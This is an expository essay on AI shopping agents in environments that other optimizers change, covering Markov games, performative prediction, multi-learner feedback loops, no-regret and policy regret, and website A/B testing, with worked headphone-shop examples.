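# AI agents in environments that other optimizers are changing at the same time

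## Agents, optimizers and environments that respond

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a person or a firm, such as clicking, booking, buying or trading. It usually acts in an environment that someone else owns and that other systems keep changing. Shops run experiments on their pages, sellers change prices, and rival agents compete for the same goods. Researchers in machine learning and economics study how these changes alter the agent's environment, what goes wrong when several systems adapt to one another, and when that adaptation helps the agent.

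Suppose a user asks an agent to buy noise-cancelling headphones for under $150, delivered by Friday. The agent searches a large online shop that is running an A/B test, which shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page and compares the results. The agent gets the version that hides delivery dates behind an extra click. A ranker, the software that orders the products, lists forty models based on what earlier visitors clicked and bought. The agent picks the third. It was $129 that morning, but a pricing algorithm has since raised the price to $139 because a competing shop ran out. The seller's language model added a line to the description last week promising comfort on long flights, and kept it because sales rose. Four pairs are left. While the agent fills in the address, other agents with similar instructions buy all four, so it has to go back to the list, whose order has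 since changed.

The purchase also changes the shop, so the next agent running the same software finds it slightly different. If the agent settles for the fifth model, the sale counts in favour of the layout with the hidden delivery dates and pushes the fifth model up the ranking. It also gives the pricing algorithm a data point at the current price and enters the sales figures that the seller's model uses to choose its wording.

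This shop is invented, but agents do buy this way. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on Black Friday and Cyber Monday from a firm that screens online orders for fraud, describes how Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok use a store's ordinary pages to browse, fill the cart, complete the forms and pay.

An *optimizer* here is any process that repeatedly changes something to raise a score. It may be software like the ranker, a team of designers who read last week's sales and move a button, or another agent. The *environment* is everything the agent observes and acts on, including pages, prices, stock and the other participants. These labels depend on which participant we are considering. For the pricing algorithm, the buying agent is part of the environment.

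### From a decision process to a game

The standard model of an agent acting alone is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a guide to multi-agent reinforcement learning, build it from states, actions, transitions and rewards. In the shop, a state is the whole situation at one moment: the page on screen, the cart, the stock, the time. The actions are what the agent can do there. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, for instance that a click on "buy" brings up a confirmation and not a notice that the item has sold out. The reward function R puts a number on how good each step is for the task. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the measure of a policy is its expected return:

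J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the expected sum of rewards from now on. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

In an MDP, P and R stay the same whatever policy the agent follows. An environment can involve chance and still be *stationary*, meaning that its rules for responding to an action stay the same over time. For example, "buy" might fail one time in twenty both today and next month. Old records are useful in a stationary environment because the same click in the same state still has the same odds. Maisonhaute and colleagues treat partial observability as a separate difficulty. The agent often sees only part of the state, and in the shop it cannot tell which version of the page it got or how many pairs the warehouse holds. In practice, partial observability is easy to confuse with a change in the rules, because one failed purchase looks the same whether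 the stock was low all along or the shop has changed its rules.

Add the other participants as players and the model becomes a Markov game. Each player has its own actions, policy and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. To find out what player i faces, average over the others' choices:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of every player except i, π₋ᵢ stands for their policies, and the sum is over all the actions they could take. P contains the shop's own rules. When the other players' policies change, the environment player i faces changes too.

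Suppose one pair is left and the first to pay gets it. If rival agents check the shop once an hour, the buying agent might win the pair nine times in ten. If the rivals' developers then make them check every minute, it might win four times in ten. Its expected return has fallen by more than half, although the shop's rules and its own policy haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an agent's return can change because others updated their policies, even if its own policy stays the same. This removes the guarantee of convergence that ordinary single-agent learning methods rely on. It also means that a policy can be best only as a response to the other agents' policies, which may be changing too.

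### Change that the agent causes

Many changes in an agent's environment have nothing to do with the agent. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that the deepest electronics discounts on Cyber Monday were 32% off the listed price, and forecasts that discounts during December would peak at 10% to 15%. An agent that shops in both periods will find different prices, and they would have differed even if shopping agents didn't exist.

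For the other sort of change, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the term *endogenous non-stationarity*. A learning problem has this property when the release of a policy π shifts the transitions or the rewards,

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a) or R_π(s, a) ≠ R(s, a),

and the shift comes about because others adapt to that policy. They then define the *train-test-deploy gap* as the difference between two returns:

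Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the policy's return under the historical transitions P. J_deploy is its return under P_π, the transitions after the other optimizers have responded to the policy. A conventional test does not reveal the difference between the two returns, because the test data come from the same historical records as the training data.

Suppose that eight in ten headphones with a "top rated" badge in the records are good, and an agent learns to buy whatever carries the badge. If a good pair scores 10 points and a bad one 0, J_train is 8. Sellers notice that the badge now brings in orders and find ways to get it for mediocre models, until only half of the badged headphones are good. J_deploy is then 5, and the gap is 3. In a real shop, the season and the product range would also have changed between the two measurements, so a drop after release does not by itself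 measure endogenous change. Isolating that change would require a comparison, perhaps with similar shops that the agent never visits.

Trivedi and colleagues show how an agent can get worse after release *because* it got better in training. They split the effect of a small change in policy into the direct effect with everyone else held still, which is positive, and the effect of everyone's response. If the responses hurt the agent and are strong enough, the total is negative even while the training score climbs. They call such a policy self-undermining. They assume for this result that the responses hurt the agent, but neither definition includes that assumption. For example, if the shop had reacted to the agents by policing its badge, so that it marked a good pair nine times in ten, J_deploy would be 9 and the gap would be −1.

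In the same paper, Trivedi and colleagues use these definitions to argue for a much larger and contested claim, that a superintelligence trained against a fixed world, an approach they call solipsistic, is unlikely to be cooperative. By cooperation they mean the process by which a society steers itself toward good equilibria and away from bad ones. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently capable system would predict how others will respond to it. They answer that no records exist of a world in which the new system is already operating, that people change their behaviour when they expect someone to predict it, and that there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. These are fair points, though a system might manage with rough forecasts that it keeps correcting. They also reply to critics who think that one well-aligned system is easier to make safe than many interacting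 ones, that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems, or that the record so far gives no cause for alarm.

One can reject the thesis and still use the definitions. For example, a script that reprices headphones every hour can cause endogenous non-stationarity without being a superintelligence.

### What the other optimizers respond to

How much of the change around an agent is endogenous depends on what the other optimizers respond to. Some follow only their own goals. A seller clearing the warehouse before a new model arrives cuts the price regardless of who is looking, and a rival agent buys the last pair of headphones because its own user wants them. Both change the buying agent's results without responding to it, since they need to know only their own stock, costs and instructions.

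The A/B test and the ranker rely on pooled records of clicks and purchases, so they respond to the average visitor, and a single agent's purchase counts no more than anyone else's. How much agents as a group can shift that average depends on their share, which is still tiny among purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, which would be about ten orders in an experiment that ends after 60,000. Agents could have more influence on a test scored on clicks, since an agent may open many pages for one purchase, and their share of orders doesn't measure their share of web traffic. But where tests are scored on purchases, agents for now mostly encounter pages tuned to people, and whether those pages suit agents is partly luck.

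Responding to this particular agent is harder, because the optimizer has to recognise the agent and then observe what it did. Recognition is easiest where agents identify themselves, and Forter points merchants to two schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, that let an agent prove who it is with every request. The bluntest response is to refuse access. Amazon blocks outside agents, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), while other retailers set different limits.

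Finer tuning, such as rewriting a description until one brand of agent picks the product, requires feedback on what worked, and sellers have little of it. According to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), retailers cannot yet tie agents' visits to purchases, since a shopper may have an agent compare products and then buy somewhere else. But sellers do not have to study each user's agent separately. Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November. To the extent that its copies choose alike, a seller who works out how one of them picks headphones learns something about the agents that place roughly half of those orders.

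Responses also differ in speed. Trading algorithms act within milliseconds, and in the 2010 flash crash prices fell and largely recovered within minutes. A website experiment takes days because it needs enough visitors. Regulation takes at least months. Trivedi and colleagues stress that AI can let a firm make model updates and policy changes in days that might otherwise take months, while skills, laws and customs change over weeks, months or years. The effect on an agent depends on how fast its environment changes relative to its own pace. A two-week layout test is effectively fixed during a five-minute purchase, but if the agent's developer updates it twice a year, a dozen such tests can start and finish between versions.

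### How many people let agents act for them

Published figures on AI shopping measure very different things, and the large ones mostly cover people using AI for advice. *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (PYMNTS, July 2026) gives one such figure, and Manic puts the share of Black Friday shoppers who use AI to choose at more than half. Adobe recorded 91% more AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday than a year before, but it counts people who click a link and then shop for themselves.

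Agents that can act are newer. Meta opened Muse to users on September 8, 2026, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of adopters used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. These figures are the company's own statements to investors, and setting up an agent is a weak measure of use. By a stricter measure, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports just over 3 million people who typed at least one request a week, based on internal data from some weeks after the launch. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases. They required a $100-a-month subscription until December 2, when OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and brought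 them to Europe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

Completed orders are the figure closest to the headphones case. On Forter's network, agent orders in the five days to Cyber Monday were at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. They averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. A multiple that large mostly reflects a small starting point. Together with Manic's one order in 6,150, it indicates that agent orders are rare but growing very fast.

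Surveys suggest that consumers are much more curious about AI agents than willing to let them spend money. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 37% had tried a personal AI agent, Dynamic Business reported in *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (2026) covers research in which only one consumer in ten trusts an agent to complete a transaction without approval. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) reports similar findings from Europe, where most people welcome an agent's advice but are not ready to give it control of their money.

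### Adaptation that helps the agent

Some shops adapt in ways that help agents, because a shop loses the sale when an agent cannot read its pages. Forter advises merchants to publish product data, prices and stock in a form that software can parse, and to stop blocking every automated browser as an attacker. Checkout protocols from OpenAI and Google go further by having stores give agents direct access to their checkout. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and those of businesses. Such arrangements could send the agent the delivery date as data, whereas the test layout hid it behind a click. This is endogenous non-stationarity as Trivedi and colleagues define it, since the shops change because the agents came, and here it can raise the agent's return.

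Whether the user gains as much is less certain. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov notes that the company would also gain influence over which sellers people find. The agent's operator would then have its own objective to optimize.

On Forter's network, the share of agent orders placed through stores' ordinary pages, rather than purpose-built channels, rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, when Muse launched, to 80% in the week of November 23. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move in the opposite direction, away from agents that navigate websites like a human.

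## How several optimizers behave when each adapts to the others

When a shop changes because agents use it, the agents' results change too. Their developers update the agents, and the shop then responds to the update. The simplest version of this loop has one learner whose output alters the data it learns from.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce *performative prediction*, in which a model influences the outcomes it predicts. It is a form of endogenous non-stationarity. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The owner then retrains on those data:

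θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where z comes from D(θₜ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on an example z. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Whether repeated retraining converges to a stable model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ is how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining any two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

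Suppose a buying service reserves limited-release headphones for its customers. Some reservations fail, so its software predicts how many holds it must place to get one pair, and places that many. The holds tie up stock, which makes more reservations fail. If the software predicts x, the number it turns out to need averages 1 + 0.5x. Under squared error the best prediction is the average of the data, so retraining follows the rule

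x′ = 1 + 0.5x

Starting from 0, the predictions go to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the distance to 2 halves each round. A prediction of 2 comes true, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Squared error has β = γ, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 0.5. The sequence never reaches 2 exactly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that practitioners stop once the updates fall below a threshold.

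Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions fails. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Sudden changes in outcome like this are common where people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin, where students with predicted scores below a cutoff get extra help and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

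Training on older data as well can damp the swings. If the model in the 1, 0, 1, 0 example learns from all past outcomes, its predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, and they approach ½. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining which also uses earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone.

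A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias shifts toward whatever the model predicts. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the model with the lowest error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33, with mean squared errors of 0.1875 and 0.1833. The second model exaggerates the coin's bias, but this makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. The difference in error is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly to the model. Farina and Perdomo note that without such conditions, the stable model can have the highest error of all.

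### Adding a second learner

Now a second buying service installs the same kind of software and predicts y. Its holds block the first service even more than the first service's own holds do:

x′ = 1 + 0.5x + 0.7y

y′ = 1 + 0.5y + 0.7x

If y stays at any fixed value, x converges, because its own coefficient is still 0.5. The same is true of y when x stays fixed. When both retrain, neither converges. In the table, x starts at 0 and, where there is a rival, y starts at 2.

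| Round | x, no rival | x, rival fixed at 2 | x, both retrain | y, both retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.20 | 5.38 | 5.36 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.50 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.65 | 9.93 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 32.15 | 32.15 |

In this run, x takes the same values for two rounds whether or not the rival retrains, so a short trial would not reveal the problem.

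Adding and subtracting the two equations shows where the growth comes from:

x′ + y′ = 2 + 1.2(x + y)

x′ − y′ = −0.2(x − y)

The factors 1.2 and −0.2 are the eigenvalues of the joint system. The difference between the predictions soon vanishes, while their sum keeps growing because 1.2 is greater than 1. The system has a joint fixed point at x = y = −5, but a negative number of holds is meaningless, and retraining moves the predictions away from it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar case in which competing reservation systems make phantom bookings until fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

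Many weak links between services can also together keep predictions from settling. Suppose each service's data respond with a coefficient of 0.5 to its own prediction and 0.1 to each rival's. With n services, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 0.1(n − 1). With five services it is 0.9, and the predictions settle at 10 holds each. Adding a sixth raises it to 1, and the predictions then rise by 1 hold every round.

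Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for many learners, with examples such as navigation apps whose route advice jointly changes travel times. Let εᵢ be the sensitivity of player i's data to everyone's decisions together. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ρ = √( Σ (βᵢεᵢ/γᵢ)² ) < 1

For the two buying services, ρ is about 1.22, so the condition fails, as it must for a system that doesn't settle. The condition is sufficient for settling but not necessary, since the five services that settle at 10 also fail it, with a ρ of about 1.20. A high ρ therefore means only that a system may not settle, and more learners make the condition harder to meet.

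Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners who all predict one outcome, as hedge funds might forecast a price that their own trades move. In their model the outcome moves against the predictions, so learners tend to overshoot. They prove that, for a given level of influence on the outcome, learners who take small enough steps converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. They also prove that if the learners share any fixed step size, however small, enough total influence produces chaos, in which tiny differences at the start make the long-run path unpredictable even though the rules involve no chance.

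In one paper's numerical example, all the learners start alike and use the same step size η. Near the stable point, each update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), where L is the learners' total influence. With η = 0.05 and an influence of 1 per learner, the factor is −0.89 for eight learners, which settle, and −1.1 for nine, which oscillate. The paper's simulation with the same step size and a total influence of 14 was chaotic, even with noise added to the learners' data.

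Smaller steps work in that example because the problem is overshooting. They would not help the two buying services, whose predictions push each other in the same direction. If each service moved only a tenth of the way to its new estimate, the growth factor would fall from 1.2 to 1.02, and the number of holds would still grow, but more slowly. Two repricing programs can form the same kind of loop.

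### Cycles and chaos

Learners with opposed interests may cycle instead. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A marketplace that can audit either headphones or cables each week plays this game against a counterfeiter who lists fakes in one of the two categories. Suppose both begin with headphones. The auditors find the fakes, so the counterfeiter moves to cables. The auditors follow a week later, the counterfeiter goes back to headphones, and the auditors follow again. After four weeks they are back where they started. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, and players who respond only to the other's last move never reach it.

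People also cycle through strategies when they play against each other. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had groups play the game repeatedly in a laboratory with random pairings. The groups' choices showed persistent cycles, although equilibrium theory predicts that players will randomize completely.

In 2002 Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found that two players can behave chaotically while learning a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player a little at the other's expense. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts that the zero-sum payoffs give the learning process a conserved quantity, as in the equations for the motion of planets. Chaotic paths lie finely interwoven with regular ones, so no one can predict which kind will follow from an arbitrary start. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos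 in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports that the classic payoffs produce no chaos between two players but do produce it when three play one another in a ring.

Later work examined how common this is. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with random payoffs and let both players learn from experience. Some pairs converged to fixed points, some converged to repeating cycles, and some played so irregularly that their play was effectively random. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to games with more players and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

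*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even in games with two players and two actions each. The paper also raises a fair doubt about whether the learning rules used in this line of work represent how players really learn. Players stuck in a cycle would probably notice and change their method. Random payoffs are also a poor model of a shop, where interests partly align because buyer and seller both want a sale. These results mean we can't presume in general that adaptive systems settle down if left alone, but I would not read them as a forecast that agent markets will be chaotic.

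### What no-regret learning guarantees

Even when players keep changing their actions, their long-run averages can be orderly. The standard measure is *regret*, which is what the best single action would have earned over the whole history minus what the learner earned. A no-regret algorithm drives its average regret per round toward zero whatever the other players do. In the auditing cycle, the auditors find fakes in two weeks out of four. Auditing headphones every week would have found fakes equally often, so the auditors' regret is zero even though their choices keep changing.

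If every player uses a no-regret algorithm in a game whose rules stay the same, the frequencies of their joint actions over the whole run of play approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. The result holds for any number of players, even if play cycles forever.

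But the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large. Suppose two agents must use the same payment protocol to trade. Each day they earn 2 points each if both use A, 1 point each if both use B, and nothing otherwise. Using A every day is a coarse correlated equilibrium. So is using B every day, which earns half as much, and so is alternating together between the two, which averages 1.5 points. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025) show in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* that in a fixed game, any coarse correlated equilibrium can emerge from no-regret play. The no-regret guarantee therefore doesn't determine which outcome the players reach or how good it is, and play on any given day can differ sharply from the average.

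Farina and Perdomo apply the idea to performative prediction. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm, then a random draw from the history of jointly deployed models is approximately stable. This holds for any number of learners, however strongly they influence the data, so it does not require ρ < 1. The randomness is essential because a single stable model may not exist, and where one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means researchers know of no efficient general method.

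They suggest this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That is right if "runaway" means that owners keep finding reasons to retrain. But the behaviour can still become extreme. Suppose the headphone shop limits each buying service to 20 holds per pair, and the software never predicts more than that. Retraining on the latest data takes both services to the limit by the eighth round. At that limit, each service needs 25 holds on average, so 20 is the best prediction allowed. The system is then stable, with both services holding as much stock as the shop permits.

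The guarantee also weakens when the game changes. In an example from Crippa and colleagues, two sellers choose between prices of 1 and 2. Customers care little about price in the first half of the season and a lot in the second, so the better price falls from 2 to 1. In 750 simulated seasons, both sellers used Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm. Play converged to 2 in the first half but did not converge to 1 in the second. An algorithm can have low regret against the best single price for the whole season and still be slow to switch when the better price changes.

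One proposal is to compare the learner with the best sequence of actions that changes only a limited number of times. Algorithms that do well on this measure, including no-regret algorithms restarted at suitable intervals, can follow the equilibria of a changing game if the changes are rare enough relative to the length of play.

### Regret when the opponent reacts

Ordinary regret has a deeper flaw in an environment that responds to the agent. It asks what another action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, although the opponent would have moved differently had the agent done so. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe this as a situation in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. They propose *policy regret*, which lets the opponent's reactions change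 along with the actions. If uₜ is the payoff in round t, which may depend on all actions so far, the two measures against a fixed action a are:

Regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Suppose an agent orders a shirt every week. Ordering one size is worth 3 points to the user. Ordering three sizes and returning two is worth 4, because one is sure to fit. After any week with returns, the shop adds a fee that reduces the value of the next order by 2 points. Over ten weeks, always ordering one size earns 30 points. Always ordering three earns 22, with 4 points in the first week and 2 in each of the other nine.

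| Over ten weeks | Always one size | Always three sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 30 | 22 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |
| Policy regret | 0 | 8 |

The worse policy scores better on ordinary regret because the calculation leaves out the fee that ordering three sizes triggers a week later. With any given week's fee already decided, ordering three sizes that week is worth one point more than ordering one.

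An agent that orders three sizes in a share q of the weeks averages 3 − q points a week in the long run. Its regret is 1 − q points a week and its policy regret is q, so it can lower one only by raising the other. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that against some opponents that react to the agent, low regret of one kind always means high regret of the other.

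What an agent can achieve depends on how many of its past actions the opponent responds to. An opponent has bounded memory if its response depends only on the agent's last m actions. The shop's fee depends only on what the agent did the previous week, so m is 1. Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to such opponents by having it repeat one action throughout each batch of rounds and learn only from the batch's average payoff.

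The shirt example shows why this works. An agent that alternates every week sees 4 points whenever it orders three sizes and 1 point whenever it orders one, because the fee for the returns is always charged against the single-size order. It therefore wrongly ranks three sizes higher. If it alternates in four-week batches, the two choices tie at an average of 2.5 points. With eight-week batches, three sizes average 2.25 points and one size averages 2.75, so the agent correctly ranks one size higher. An experiment has to run longer than the environment's reaction to it, and how much longer depends on how large the reaction is.

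Batching slows learning. For an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions and sees only the payoff of the one it took, batching gives a policy regret that grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, the average policy regret per round is about 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. Average ordinary regret can fall faster, to about 0.03 and 0.001. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general.

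No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unbounded memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that looks only at the agent's first action and, if it was wrong, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. A shop that permanently closes an account because its first order looked automated would be close to this. The agent cannot discover the rule without risking a penalty that it cannot undo. Its ordinary regret is still zero, since no later action would have made any difference. Most shops presumably combine fees that lapse after a while with bans that do not. An agent's developer would benefit from finding out which mistakes are reversible before letting the agent experiment.

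The prospects are better when the opponent also learns gradually. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that if two players both use *stable* no-regret algorithms, both will also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other side's last few actions barely alters its behaviour. Many standard algorithms are stable, including Exp3. The shirt shop's fee isn't, because a single order switches it on or off.

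### Who leads and who follows

When one side adapts much faster than the other, it can treat the other as fixed. If a seller's software adjusts every hour and a buying agent's policy changes twice a year, the software can fully adapt to the policy long before it changes again. The slower side is then effectively the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. When both sides adapt at similar speeds, neither can treat the other as fixed, and the cycles described above become possible.

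A leader has an advantage only if it anticipates the response. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that publishes a rule for granting loans, after which applicants adjust their details to fit it. The performatively optimal rule is the one that serves the bank best once those adjustments are taken into account. A bank that merely retrains on the latest applications will at best reach a stable rule, as with the biased coin. Narang and colleagues make the same distinction for several learners. Ordinary retraining fits each model to the current data without accounting for how the model's own choices shape those data.

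Whether leading helps also depends on the game. With the two payment protocols, an agent that visibly commits to protocol A gives a faster partner a strong incentive to follow, and both earn 2 points. But leading hurts the auditors in the auditing game. If they choose a category each Monday and keep to it all week, a counterfeiter who can switch categories the next day is exposed for one day in seven. The auditors would do better to draw the category at random every morning, which finds the fakes about half the time even if the counterfeiter knows the procedure.

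A difference in speed does not by itself make a system settle. Suppose the first buying service retrains so often that it fully adjusts between updates by the second. It then always reaches x = 2 + 1.4y, and the slow service's rule becomes

y′ = 1 + 0.5y + 0.7(2 + 1.4y) = 2.4 + 1.48y

The slow service now faces a growth factor of 1.48 at each of its updates, so the holds still multiply.

Whether an agent is a follower or a leader can depend on the timescale. During one purchase, it has to work with whatever layout a website test gives it, but between the agent's updates, successive tests can adapt the shop to its habits. A developer who picks a version of the agent by its score on last season's pages is treating the shop as fixed, as a follower would, even though the shop will have months to respond to that version.

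## Website experiments and the identification of agents

An A/B test like the headphone shop's changes the pages an agent works with, and the test's results then include the agent's behaviour. How much either effect matters depends on how the shop assigns visitors to layouts and whether it can tell agents from people.

### How a test runs

In the headphone shop's experiment, A is the usual layout and B is the one with the hidden delivery dates. When a visitor arrives, the shop's software identifies them by their account if they have logged in, and otherwise by a cookie, a small file that the site stores in the browser. A formula then uses this identifier to choose A or B. The choice works like a coin toss, except that the same identifier always gets the same layout. A visitor who got B on Monday gets B again on Friday, unless the cookie has gone.

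The software counts visitors only once they reach a page where the layouts differ, since someone who leaves from the home page can't have reacted to a delivery date. It then logs what they click and whether they buy. Suppose that after two weeks 30,000 visitors have seen each layout, and 5.0% of those who saw A bought something, compared with 5.4% of those who saw B. The difference is 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.76. The interval excludes zero, so by the usual convention the shop launches B for everyone.

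A website testing project takes much longer than the measurement itself. In interviews for *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), six people who run large tests in US e-commerce put the time from first idea to final decision at three months to over a year. Tests that change similar parts of a page compete for the same visitors and have to run one after another.

A *bandit algorithm* acts on the results while the test is still running. It treats each layout like a slot machine with an unknown payout and sends more visitors to the one with the best results so far. In the ε-greedy version, the software keeps a running conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, for each layout. For each new visitor, it picks a layout at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the current leader. It then records whether the visitor bought and updates the rates. With two layouts and ε at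 10%, the leader gets 95% of the traffic on average. If the other layout overtakes it, that layout gets the 95% share starting with the next visitor.

The random picks are necessary because early results can mislead. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) contrasts ε-greedy with a purely greedy algorithm, which always shows the layout with the best results so far and may stay with the worse layout forever after an unlucky start. Another method, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to the score of any layout that few visitors have seen, so that the algorithm shows it often enough to judge it fairly.

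### Layouts and prices that differ between visits

Whether an agent sees the same layout each time it visits the shop depends on where the agent runs. An agent in the user's own browser has the user's cookies and login, so it keeps getting the same layout. An agent that starts every task in a fresh browser on a remote server has no cookie, so unless it logs in, the shop assigns it a layout at random each time. If five independent 50/50 tests affect the pages it uses, the chance that two such visits get the same combination is 1 in 32.

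Suppose the agent has learned to read the delivery date under the price and then click the orange button. This works on some visits, but on others there is no date under the price, although neither the shop's rules nor the agent has changed. Once the shop launches layout B for everyone, the routine fails permanently. Benchmark tasks on live sites expire in the same way. If a bandit algorithm assigns the layouts, the probability of seeing each one also depends on how other visitors have behaved, and some of those visitors may be agents.

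Prices can vary in the same way. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes an investigation of Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' stores. In September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same moment, put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store in their carts, took screenshots and left without buying. The five sessions covered Safeway and Target stores and involved 437 people. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some had five. A carton of eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Within a store, shoppers fell into four to eight groups, with everyone in a group seeing the same prices, and the total for the same basket varied by about 7%.

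Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart’s Hidden Price Games* (December 9, 2025) projects a cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four. This figure is based on the 193 submissions that the investigators considered good enough to analyse, and it assumes that the price gap they found would last all year. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart's price-testing programme was meant to help grocers learn what kinds of prices customers would pay.

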